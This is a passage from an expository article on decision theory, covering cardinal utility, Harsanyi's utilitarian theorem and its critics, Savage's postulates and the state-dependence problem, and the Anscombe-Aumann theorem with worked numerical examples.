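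- Nobody can compare her 0.6 with another person's number and conclude that one of them gets more out of €50.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's test with the tea falls under the third warning.

### Two people with the same choices

Suppose Clara is the sort of person Bernoulli had in mind. The three prizes are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to her, and she values a lottery at the average worth of its prizes. The same prizes are worth 0, 0.36 and 1 to Emil. He dislikes putting his welfare at risk, so he takes the square root of each worth before averaging.

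| | €0 | €50 | €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Clara | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Worth to Emil | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Number Clara averages | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Number Emil averages | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical, so Clara and Emil make the same choice between any two lotteries over these prizes. Both satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and an analyst who applies the theorem will assign them the same function.

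The first €50 is worth more than the second to Clara, and less than the second to Emil. Each can have either €50 for certain or an even chance of €100. If €100 is worth 1 to each of them and getting nothing is worth 0, the gamble's average worth is 0.5. Clara takes the €50 for Bernoulli's reason, because it is worth more than 0.5 to her. Emil also takes the €50, although it is worth only 0.36 to him. Diminishing marginal utility cannot explain his caution, because his marginal utility increases.

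The same argument works for any increasing function f with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, not only the square root. Suppose the prizes are worth f(0), f(0.6) and f(1) to someone. If he undoes f before averaging, he will choose as Clara does. Choices among sure prizes don't distinguish these people either, because they all prefer €100 to €50 and €50 to nothing. The theorem therefore allows €50 to be worth anything between 0 and 1.

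Arrow would have answered that there is no difference between Clara and Emil, since "worth" has no meaning beyond what people choose. But if asked which €50 would make the greater difference to their lives, they would give opposite answers. The disagreement is over whether economists may use those answers, and no theorem about lotteries can decide it. Allais thought they should, and according to Quiggin he held that a proper analysis needs a cardinal function for wealth under certainty and a separate description of the person's attitude to uncertainty.

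The profession mostly sided with Arrow. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) describe a consensus after the debates that the function is cardinal in the mathematical sense but is not the index of goodness that economists believed in at the end of the nineteenth century. Baccelli and Mongin connect economists' reluctance to admit cardinal utility with their conviction that choices are the data that matter most.

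### Adding up people's welfare

The dispute matters outside economic theory largely because some economists wanted, from the start, to use the function for more than predicting who buys insurance. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility*, proposed measuring marginal utility from choices involving risk to help determine how society should distribute income. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own game theory treats utility as something players can transfer to each other.

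John Harsanyi, an economist who wanted to justify utilitarianism, held in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) that both fields use the same concept of utility. He asked readers to imagine choosing between societies without knowing which place in them they would occupy. Someone who has an equal chance of being anybody and maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose the society whose worst-off members do best.

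In 1955 Harsanyi added a theorem that does without the imaginary chooser. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. Society's preferences among lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

By the third assumption, society's value for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual utilities U₁, …, Uₙ, because two lotteries with the same list leave everybody indifferent. Now mix two lotteries in equal parts. By the first assumption, each person's utility for the mixture is the average of her utilities for the two lotteries, and by the second, society's value is an average as well. The same holds for unequal mixtures. A function that turns averages into averages in this way has to be a weighted sum plus a constant:

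W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c.

Harsanyi saw this as a derivation of utilitarianism, the doctrine that society should maximise the sum of people's welfare. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that the U's may not measure welfare. If €100 is to be divided between two people like Emil, their U's add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 if each gets €50 and to 1 if one of them gets everything, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights favours sharing. But their welfare adds up to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 if they share and to 1 if they don't, so a utilitarian would give all the money to one of them. With two people like Clara, both sums favour sharing, but a planner who knows only how people choose among lotteries cannot tell the two pairs apart. For people like Emil, Harsanyi's sum adds up the square roots of their welfare and so gives priority to whoever is worse off, which may be a good policy but is not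 utilitarianism.

John Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991. Ranking societies by U₁ + U₂ gives the same order as ranking them by e^(U₁) × e^(U₂), and e^U represents a person's preferences as well as U does. Harsanyi's theorem yields a sum because he chose to write each person's preferences in the expected-utility form. If he had chosen the exponentials, the result would have been a product, which nobody would have called utilitarian.

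Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, replied that his critics had overlooked von Neumann and Morgenstern's clear statement that their theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in the act of gambling. Harsanyi called this **process utility** and distinguished it from **outcome utility**, which a person gets from the prize itself. Suppose someone pays €2 for one chance in a thousand of €1,000. She may enjoy the suspense, or she may need €1,000 for a car without which she can't take a job. In the second case, winning rather than losing must matter to her more than a thousand times as much as the €2. Harsanyi reasoned that if the theory excludes suspense, her utility function can only reflect how important the prizes are to her, and a planner may use it as a measure of welfare.

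The reply answers the complaint that Harsanyi was adding up people's taste for gambling, but it doesn't answer the problem Emil poses. Emil gets no thrill from a draw and doesn't care how many draws it takes to reach a prize, so his process utility is zero. He is cautious because he minds the spread in how well his life might go. To exclude him, Harsanyi needs the further premise that a rational person values a gamble at exactly the average welfare it offers. Bernoulli adopted this rule without argument, and the philosopher John Broome later named it "Bernoulli's hypothesis". A reader who accepts it can infer welfare from choices among lotteries, but the axioms do not imply it, because Emil satisfies them all.

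### The chance of doing better than a benchmark

Another interpretation of the function does not involve worth. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, noticed that a utility function scaled to run from 0 to 1 has the mathematical form of a probability distribution. They interpret the utility of a prize as the probability that the prize is at least as good as a random benchmark.

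For Clara, the benchmark is €50 with probability 0.6 and €100 with probability 0.4. A sure €50 does at least as well as the benchmark with probability 0.6, and a sure €100 always does. If these probabilities are used as utilities, a coin flip between €50 and €100 has expected utility 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which is also its probability of doing at least as well as the benchmark. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by this probability, provided the benchmark is independent of the lottery.

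This reading explains how the function can be cardinal when the ranking of prizes is only ordinal. Clara only has to know whether she prefers a prize to the benchmark, and stretching the scale of worth doesn't change that. The function is cardinal because its values are probabilities. The gap of 0.4 between €50 and €100 is the probability that the benchmark is better than €50 but no better than €100. Emil has the same benchmark as Clara, and his view of the second €50 doesn't affect the gap.

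Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark might be what the person would get by walking away from the lotteries altogether, a target she must reach but doesn't know exactly, or what someone in her position can fairly expect. Caution then has a different explanation from Bernoulli's. A person whose function flattens as the prizes grow gives most of the probability to low benchmarks, so a modest prize will probably meet the benchmark and she has little reason to gamble for more. If the likeliest benchmark is her current wealth, the function steepens up to that point and flattens beyond it, which is the shape experimenters often find when people think in terms of gains and losses.

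They admit that none of the three suggestions fully convinces them, and nothing in Clara's choices shows that she has a benchmark in mind. Still, the benchmark reading fits every choice that Bernoulli's does. It would also make Harsanyi's sum a strange measure of welfare, because people who expect little from life would get high numbers for small prizes, and a planner who added up the numbers would count them as well provided for.

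## Savage's theory, in which acts yield only prizes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only when the probabilities are given, and they are not given for a horse race, a war or a new product. Savage started from a person's preferences among acts and derived from them both her probabilities for events and her utilities for prizes. She never has to rank a lottery, because every act yields a prize once the facts are known.

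### States, prizes and acts

Savage's best-known example is an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside it. He has three options:

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
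| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Savage's theory can be set out as a table in which the rows are acts, the columns are **states** of the world, and the entries are prizes. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. Savage called prizes "consequences", by which he meant "anything that may happen to the person", so a ruined breakfast counts as one. An act is defined by its row, so two acts that yield the same prize in every state are the same act.

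Savage handles further complications by enlarging the table. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage doubles the number of states. If a ruined omelet would force the cook to choose between toast and a restaurant, Savage splits the first act into two. Enlarging the table also turns a two-stage act into a one-stage act. Anna's two-stage act gave her a coin flip if horse s won and €50 if horse t won. In the larger table, it yields a prize in each of four states, one for each combination of horse and coin, and its expected utility is still 0.6.

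### The postulates

Savage imposes seven conditions on a person's preferences among acts, and says that he would use them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". In plain words:

1. P1: She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
2. P2: If two acts yield the same prizes outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared prizes are.
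3. P3: If she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers to receive it in any event she thinks possible, whatever she gets otherwise.
4. P4: If she would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B, the same is true of any other prize worth winning.
5. P5: She prefers some prize to some other.
6. P6: If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's prize on any one of them leaves her preference unchanged.
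7. P7: If she finds an act at least as good as every prize that a second act might yield, she finds it at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at least as good" replaced by "no better".

P2 plays the role that independence plays in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, and so buys it without knowing. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. Many economists now use that name for P2 itself, but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used it for an informal idea that motivates P2.

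P2 rules out Allais's choices. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The pair A and B differs from the pair C and D only in the prize that both options share on tickets 12 to 100, so P2 requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Savage picked A and D when he first heard the problem, but after arranging the prizes this way he decided that choosing D had been a mistake. Since the table contains only prizes, he did not need to assume anything about draws within draws. But Allais's point about certainty still applies. Ellsberg's urns later became the other standard objection to P2.

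P6 sounds the most technical, and Savage defended it with an example about a coin. Suppose Anna would rather bet on horse s than on horse t, and she picks a coin and tosses it many times. Any one sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that she would still prefer the bet on s even if the bet on t also paid out when that sequence came up. She doesn't have to think the coin is fair.

### From bets to probabilities, and then to utilities

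Savage begins his proof with bets. If Anna would rather stake €100 on s than on t, she considers s more likely. By P4, she would still prefer to bet on s if the stake were €50. By P2, her preference stays the same if both bets also pay out in some third event. Her ranking of events therefore behaves as a ranking by probability should.

Savage derives numerical probabilities by dividing the world into many almost equally likely events and counting them. Suppose Anna thinks all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses are equally likely. She prefers a bet on horse s to a bet on 614 of the sequences, but prefers a bet on 615 of them to the bet on s. Her probability for s is then between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow this range toward a single number. P6 guarantees that such fine divisions exist.

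Savage can now show what von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume, that Anna cares only about the probability of each prize. Let B and C be equally likely events that cannot both happen. She is indifferent between an act that yields €100 on B and €50 otherwise, and one that yields €100 on C and €50 otherwise. By P2 she remains indifferent if both acts yield the same other prize outside B and C. So she never minds swapping prizes between equally likely events, and a series of swaps can turn any act into any other that gives the same prizes with the same probabilities.

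Savage's theory can't represent Anna's preference for betting on the horse she once rode as a preference for the bet itself, if she thinks the horses have equal chances. It must either assign that horse a higher probability or describe the prizes more fully, for example as "€100 and the pleasure of having backed the right horse".

Savage still has to prove independence. Suppose Anna prefers act f to act g. We can divide the world into ten equally likely events, so that within each one f and g yield their prizes with the same probabilities as they do overall. The ten events are all alike to her, so if she found g at least as good as f on one of them, she would on all ten. Applying P2 ten times, she would then find g at least as good as f overall. Since she doesn't, she must prefer f on each event, whatever she gets on the other nine. This is independence for mixtures that give f or g a chance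 of 1/10, and Savage extends it to every other chance.

Acts now satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so Savage reuses their proof, which he says he virtually copied. It yields the expected-utility formula, with the agent's own probabilities for events in place of given ones. P7 extends the formula to acts with infinitely many possible prizes. The utility function takes only prizes as input, although Savage had to turn acts into lotteries to derive it.

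Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, keep Savage's probabilities but show that the detour through lotteries is unnecessary. Suppose an act yields €100 if s wins and €50 if t wins, and Anna finds €50 as good as a 3/4 chance of €100. Horse t has a probability of 0.4, so they pick out a part of the event "t wins" that has a probability of 0.3. On that part they replace the €50 with €100, and on the rest of the event they replace it with nothing. By P2, Anna is indifferent to this change. The act is now a bet that pays €100 with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If €100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, this is also the act's expected utility. Every act can be turned into a bet on €100 in the same way, and Anna prefers the bet with the higher chance of winning. The hard part is showing that the same 3/4 works inside every event.

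### Imaginary states and imaginary acts

P6 fails if the only events are that s wins and that t wins. Anna prefers €50 for certain to the bet on s, because its expected utility is 0.75 against 0.6. If we change the bet so that it also yields €100 when t wins, she gets €100 for certain and prefers the bet to the €50. We can't make a smaller change to avoid this reversal, because there are no smaller events on which to make it.

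Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first excludes infinitely many separate events that are equally likely and possible. The second, solvability, requires that if raising a prize throughout an event would take an act from worse than another act to better, raising it on some part of the event would make the two equally good. This allows a finite set of equally likely states, but only if there are at most two levels of prize. With three prizes, events must again be divisible. A €50 bet on s is better than nothing and worse than a €100 bet on s, so there must be some part of "s wins" on which €100 is as good as €50 on the whole event.

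Savage requires a person to rank every conceivable act, which is hardest to do for constant acts, those that yield the same prize in every state. In the omelet problem, one constant act yields a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Another yields a five-egg omelet and destroys one good egg, even if that egg was rotten. Savage needs these acts because he defines a preference between two prizes as a preference between the constant acts that yield them.

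Constant acts are easy to imagine when the prizes are sums of money. But the more fully a prize specifies what happens to the person, the less sense it makes to receive it in every state, and full descriptions are hard to avoid.

### Mr. Smith's wife

Savage discussed the difficulty in his book, using the example of a man going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. This appears to violate P3. Savage answered that the prizes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than the bathing suit itself. The man's ranking of these prizes does not depend on where the picnic is.

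Aumann objected in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 volume with Savage's reply. Aumann imagined a man whose wife must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Money may mean much less to him if she dies, so the problem isn't limited to goods like the bathing suit.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, gives the man, Mr. Smith, several possible reactions to his wife's death and works out what his bets would reveal. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If she lives, he values a sum of money at its face value, and if she dies, he becomes cautious and values it at only its square root. We offer him a stake on one of two events. The first is that she lives and a further one-in-five draw succeeds, which has a probability of 0.1. The second is that she dies, which has a probability of 0.5.

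| Stake | Value if he bets on the 0.1 event | Value if he bets on the 0.5 event |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| €9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

His choice of event changes with the stake, so he violates P4 and his bets do not give a consistent ranking of events. In another of Baccelli's cases, Mr. Smith would renounce the world if his wife died, and money would be a burden to him. He satisfies P4 but violates P3, and he would rather stake €1 on an impossible event than on her death, as if her death were the less likely of the two.

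At least the postulates detect these cases. Suppose instead that money would be worth exactly half as much to him if she died. An act that yields x euros if she lives and y if she dies is then worth

0.5x + 0.5 × (y/2) = 0.75 × (⅔x + ⅓y).

Mr. Smith's choices are identical to those of a man who values money equally in both events and gives his wife a two-thirds chance of surviving. They satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the theorem yields a probability of 2/3, although he believes it is 1/2. Baccelli imagines that Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants his opinion before deciding whether to have the operation. If she infers it from his bets, she will be too optimistic.

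The same arithmetic works for any preferences that satisfy the postulates. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we can multiply the probability of any possible state by any positive number, as long as we divide the utilities in that state by the same number and the probabilities still add up to 1. Everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates could therefore have the same probabilities for the possible states. If Mr. Smith did not care about money after his wife's death, his bets would suggest that he was certain she would live. Savage's probabilities are unique only if each prize has the same utility in every state, which no choice among acts can establish. Rescaling does not affect the order of the prizes or the relative sizes of the utility differences between them, which are the same in every possible state.

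Savage wrote back that the difficulties were serious, but he was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He still proposed to describe prizes so that their value did not depend on the state, though he knew this would sound grotesque. For example, he would have to say that he did not mind being hanged as long as it did not damage his health or reputation.

Including the survival of Mr. Smith's wife in the prize preserves state independence but creates a problem for constant acts, which yield the same prize in every event. If the prize is "€100 and a living wife", he must rank an act that yields a living wife even if she dies in the operation. If the prize is just "€100", he can receive it whether or not she survives, but its value to him may depend on whether she does. Neither problem matters much to someone who only wants to predict bets, because the formula gives the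 right choices even with the wrong probability. But statisticians use Savage's theorem to justify treating probabilities as a person's beliefs, so they need the probabilities to match those beliefs.

Removing a postulate doesn't solve the problem either. Abdellaoui and Wakker report a proof by Lorenz Hartmann that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates when acts may have infinitely many prizes. In *A simplified approach to subjective expected utility*, Stanca (2020) obtains versions of the theorem in which utility may vary with the state, but then choices alone cannot separate utility from probability. Baccelli concludes that the analyst needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as what Mr. Smith would choose if he were told the operation's chance of success.

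### Prizes that are gambles in disguise

Savage had already found a closely related problem in his own theory. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible is worth having only if he manages to take a long vacation somewhere warm, and he may need the money if someone in his family falls ill. If we describe Jones's situation in more detail, each of these apparently sure prizes is an act whose outcome depends on events he knows nothing about yet.

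Savage thought that, in principle, a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and its prizes are whole futures. He remarked that we cannot even plan a picnic that way. So people work with a **small world** that has a few states and a few prizes, and each of those prizes is an act in the "grand world" of the full decision. He suspected that a true prize, free of all uncertainty, is an ideal we may never come close to.

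Suppose Jones thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, and he will get his vacation only in a boom. The convertible is worth 3 to him in a boom and 1 in a slump, and going without a car is worth 0. If an analyst offers him the convertible as the prize in a bet, a bet on a boom is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him and a bet on a slump is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With enough coin tosses to supply the other states, Jones's choices satisfy all the postulates. The theorem then gives the boom a probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the analyst has made the same mistake as Mrs. Smith.

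Savage called such a situation a **pseudo-microcosm**, a small world that satisfies the postulates but yields the wrong probabilities. To his surprise, its utilities are always right. The convertible's average worth in the grand world, here 2, serves as its utility in the small one. So an analyst can treat prizes as sure things and still get a correct utility function on them, even though that function really assigns numbers to gambles.

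The probabilities are right too if the advantage of one prize over another is the same, on average, whichever small-world event occurs. This is plausible for a lottery in which someone draws numbers from a drum, since the numbers have no other effect on Jones's life. Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in practice. But he could not find a way to check this without requiring the person to take the grand world seriously, which he admitted was a reason for caution.

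### Many sums of money in place of many states

Savage put no restrictions on the prizes but needed infinitely many states. Peter Wakker and others allow any set of states, even just two (such as which of two horses wins a race), but require prizes that vary continuously, as sums of money nearly do. The analyst then measures utility by trading a better prize in one event against a worse prize in another.

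Suppose Frida tells us that she is indifferent between the two acts in each row:

| One act | The other act |
|---|---|
| €0 if s wins, €900 if t wins | €100 if s wins, €100 if t wins |
| €100 if s wins, €900 if t wins | €400 if s wins, €100 if t wins |
| €400 if s wins, €900 if t wins | €900 if s wins, €100 if t wins |

In every row, moving from the first act to the second lowers Frida's prize from €900 to €100 if t wins. If s wins, it raises her prize from €0 to €100 in the first row, from €100 to €400 in the second, and from €400 to €900 in the third. These three gains offset the same loss, so they are equally large in utility, and we can give €0, €100, €400 and €900 the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. We have not yet used any probabilities, but we can now find them from the first row, where a gain of 1 if s wins balances a loss of 3 − 1 = 2 if t wins. Frida must therefore consider s twice as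 likely as t, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In his proof, Savage finds the probabilities first and then the utilities.

The main axiom, **trade-off consistency**, requires that steps that are equal in one measurement be equal in every other. When we measure on horse t instead, a loss from €225 to €100 if s wins offsets Frida's step from €0 to €100, so it must also offset her step from €100 to €400. The cautious Mr. Smith violates the axiom. For him, the step from €0 to €100 is as large as the step from €100 to €200 if his wife lives, but as large as the step from €100 to €400 if she dies. The Mr. Smith who would value money half as much after her death satisfies the axiom, and the method still gives his probability as 2/3.

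This is an improvement for an investor who is considering two or three scenarios and can imagine any sum of money in each. It doesn't help the cook, because there is no continuous range of omelets between the one with five eggs and the one with six.

### Does utility need an upper limit?

Savage believed that the utility of money has an upper limit, but he chose not to make this a postulate because statisticians often assume, for convenience, that the penalty for an error grows with its square, which has no limit. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, he wrote that he and Peter Fishburn had discovered, to his surprise, that his postulates already imply the limit.

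To see why, suppose utility has no upper limit, and let f be Bernoulli's coin game with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility. A version of the game that stops paying after n flips has an expected utility of n, and f is at least as good as that version for every n. So f is better than any sure prize. Let f′ be the same game with a better prize for heads on the first flip. By P3, f′ is better than f. But f is better than every prize that f′ could yield, so by P7 f is at least as good as f′, which contradicts the result from P3.

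Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, attributes bounded utility in Savage's theory to the requirement that a person rank every conceivable act. He drops this requirement, keeps Savage's other postulates and adds a condition he calls truncation-continuity. Roughly, if Anna prefers one act to another, she must still prefer it after we cap its best prizes at some sufficiently high level. Utility can then be unbounded, and the theory covers acts whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which is widely used in statistics. Anna no longer has to rank acts like the coin game, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank all of them.

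## Anscombe and Aumann's acts that yield lotteries

Savage needed infinitely many states because he had to derive a person's probabilities without assuming any. In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), Anscombe and Aumann instead used the known probabilities of a roulette wheel to measure a person's probabilities for a horse race.

Anscombe and Aumann began by distinguishing two meanings of "probability", in a passage that Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) quote at length in *About Subjective Probability*. The original meaning, which belongs to logic, is roughly how plausible something is. The other belongs to physics, and we find it by counting successes in repeated trials. Anscombe and Aumann wanted to define the first in terms of the second.

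Suppose Clara can choose between a bet that pays €100 if horse s wins and a lottery ticket that pays €100 with probability p. She will take the bet if p is very small and the ticket if p is large. Her probability that s wins is the value of p at which she switches, say 0.25.

This definition doesn't by itself ensure that Clara's numbers add up to 1. She might switch at 0.25 for s and at 0.6 for t, although one of the two horses must win. Even if her numbers did add up to 1, they might not predict her choices among more complicated bets. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives conditions that rule out both problems.

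### The 1963 version

Anscombe and Aumann called an ordinary lottery over prizes a roulette lottery. A horse lottery assigns a roulette lottery to each horse that might win. We can write it as a list, so that [coin flip, €50] yields a coin flip for €100 or nothing if s wins, and €50 if t wins. They also allowed roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries, as when a coin flip decides whether Clara holds the bet on s or the bet on t. A gamble can therefore have three stages, with one roulette lottery before the race and another after it.

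They assumed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold twice, once for lotteries over prizes and once for lotteries over horse lotteries. This gives Clara two utility functions: U for roulette lotteries and V for horse lotteries. Both run from 0 for a certainty of nothing to 1 for a certainty of €100. Two further assumptions connect them:

- **Monotonicity in the prizes**: if Clara finds one roulette lottery at least as good as another, putting it in the other's place for any one horse never makes a horse lottery worse.
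- **Reversal of order**: she doesn't care whether someone spins the wheel before the race or after it.

Reversal of order limits how Clara can value the two bets. Suppose a coin decides before the race whether she gets the bet on s or the bet on t. Alternatively, she could watch the race and then flip a coin for €100, whichever horse won. Either way, her chance of €100 is one half if s wins and one half if t wins, so by reversal of order she is indifferent. The first gamble is worth half the value of the bet on s plus half the value of the bet on t. The second is worth 1/2, because the race has no effect on it. The values of the two bets must therefore add up to 1, so Clara cannot switch at 0.25 for one horse and 0.6 for the other.

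The lecture notes *Subjective Probability* add the condition that if Clara prefers one lottery to another, she also prefers getting the first whichever horse wins to getting the second whichever horse wins. Without this condition, she could be indifferent between all horse lotteries, and nobody could infer her probabilities from her preferences.

The original proof uses the same reversal to value any horse lottery. JonahS (2014), in *"A Definition of Subjective Probability" by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of notes on the website LessWrong, calls this step the core of the theorem. Take [coin flip, €50]. On Clara's scale the coin flip is worth 0.5 and the €50 is worth 0.6, which add up to 1.1. To bring the total down to 1, give her the horse lottery with probability 1/1.1 and nothing otherwise. By monotonicity we can replace the €50 with a 60% ticket, so she now has a 5/11 chance of €100 if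 s wins and a 6/11 chance if t wins. By reversal of order, this is as good as a wheel that gives her the bet on s with probability 5/11 and the bet on t with probability 6/11. Its value is

5/11 × 0.25 + 6/11 × 0.75 = 5.75/11.

Multiplying by 1.1 to undo the scaling gives 0.575 for the original horse lottery. This equals 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.6, its expected utility.

### The version economists use now

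Most later work leaves out the wheel before the race, using a shorter version that goes back to Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970). An act assigns a lottery to each horse, and Clara has to rank only these acts. We mix two acts horse by horse, so an equal mixture of the bet on s and the bet on t yields a coin flip for €100 if either s or t wins.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos list five axioms. Three are von Neumann and Morgenstern's ordering, continuity and independence, with acts in place of lotteries. The other two are:

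- Monotonicity: if f yields a lottery at least as good as g's for every horse, then f is at least as good as g.
- Non-triviality: Clara prefers some act to some other.

Reversal of order is no longer on the list of assumptions because the definition of a mixture now includes it. It is natural to picture "half a chance of f and half a chance of h" as a coin toss before the race. In Fishburn's mixture the coin is tossed after the race, and treating the two as interchangeable assumes reversal of order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition was hidden in much the same way.

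Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) argue in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that resolving the horse race before the lottery makes no difference for someone who maximises expected utility, but rules out some plausible choices by people who dislike unknown odds.

### The proof

The proof below covers two horses and Clara's three prizes, but it works the same way for any finite number of horses or prizes. The lottery that act f yields is f(s) if horse s wins and f(t) if horse t wins.

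Step one finds a linear utility. Clara finds no lottery better than a sure €100 and none worse than nothing. By monotonicity, the best act therefore yields €100 whichever horse wins, and the worst yields nothing whichever horse wins. Non-triviality ensures that she is not indifferent between these two. We can now match each act f with a p-ticket, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, and set V(f) = p. Their argument also shows that

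V(αf + (1 − α)g) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g).

An act that yields the same lottery whichever horse wins is just that lottery. Let U be the function V restricted to these acts. U is also linear, so U(L) is the expected utility of L, with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for the three prizes.

In the second step, we turn each act into a list of utilities, (U(f(s)), U(f(t))). The act [coin flip, €50] becomes (0.5, 0.6). If two acts have the same list, they yield equally good lotteries whichever horse wins, so by monotonicity each act is at least as good as the other, and Clara is indifferent between them. The value of an act therefore depends only on its list, and we can write V(f) = W(a, b), where a and b are the two utilities.

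Step three shows that W is a weighted sum. Mixing two acts horse by horse mixes their lists number by number, because U is linear, and it also mixes their values. So W turns mixtures of lists into mixtures of values. Let w be the value of the list (1, 0), which belongs to the bet on s, and let w′ be the value of (0, 1), which belongs to the bet on t. Mixing (1, 0) with (0, 0) shows that (a, 0) is worth aw, and in the same way (0, b) is worth bw′. Now look at the list (a/2, b/2), which we can make in two ways:

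- An equal mixture of (a, b) and (0, 0) has the value W(a, b)/2.
- An equal mixture of (a, 0) and (0, b) has the value (aw + bw′)/2.

Both are the same list, so W(a, b) = aw + bw′.

It remains to show that w and w′ are probabilities. The list (1, 1) stands for €100 whichever horse wins, which is worth 1, so w + w′ = 1. By monotonicity, neither bet is worse than nothing, so neither weight is negative. We therefore have

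V(f) = w × U(f(s)) + w′ × U(f(t)).

The weights are also unique, because w is the chance of winning on the ticket that Clara finds exactly as good as the bet on s. With w = 0.25, the act [coin flip, €50] is worth

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.575.

Clara should prefer this act to a 57% ticket, and a sure €50 to this act. If she instead gets €50 when s wins and the coin flip when t wins, the value falls to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525, because she now gets the better outcome only if the less likely horse wins.

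### What monotonicity contributes

Suppose we drop monotonicity and keep the other four axioms. A linear V on acts still exists, and we can set the zero of its scale at nothing whichever horse wins. For any lotteries L and M, an equal mixture of [L, M] and [€0, €0] is the same act as an equal mixture of [L, €0] and [€0, M]. Hence

V[L, M] = V[L, €0] + V[€0, M].

The value of an act is still a sum over the horses. Each term is linear in the probabilities of that horse's lottery, so each horse has its own utility function on prizes. Gonçalo Fonseca's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, on the HET Website, has the proof for any finite number of states. But we can't extract probabilities for the horses from this sum.

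For example, the cautious Mr. Smith values an act at half the average number of euros he gets if his wife survives her operation, plus half the average square root of the number of euros he gets if she dies. As in Savage's theory, we could replace the two halves with 0.9 and 0.1 and rescale the utilities to match, without changing any of his choices.

He satisfies every axiom except monotonicity. Compare a coin flip for €100 with a sure €30. If his wife lives, the flip gives him an expected utility of 50 and the €30 gives him 30. If she dies, the flip gives him 5 and the €30 about 5.5. He therefore prefers the flip if she lives and the €30 if she dies. But he prefers more money to less in both events, so he satisfies Savage's P3, which tests state independence using only prizes. Savage needed P4 as well to exclude him. Monotonicity over lotteries excludes him by itself, because it requires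 both his ranking of prizes and his attitude to risk to be the same in every event.

When monotonicity holds, the separate functions for the two horses rank all lotteries the same way. Because both functions are linear, they can differ only in their zero and their unit. Clara's function is 0.25 times U for s and 0.75 times U for t, and these multipliers, scaled to add up to 1, are her probabilities.

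The multiplier could still reflect both how likely a person thinks a state is and how much he values money in it, as Savage's probabilities can. If Mr. Smith values money exactly half as much after his wife's death, his preferences still satisfy monotonicity, so the objection Aumann raised to Savage in 1971 also applies to Anscombe and Aumann's theorem.

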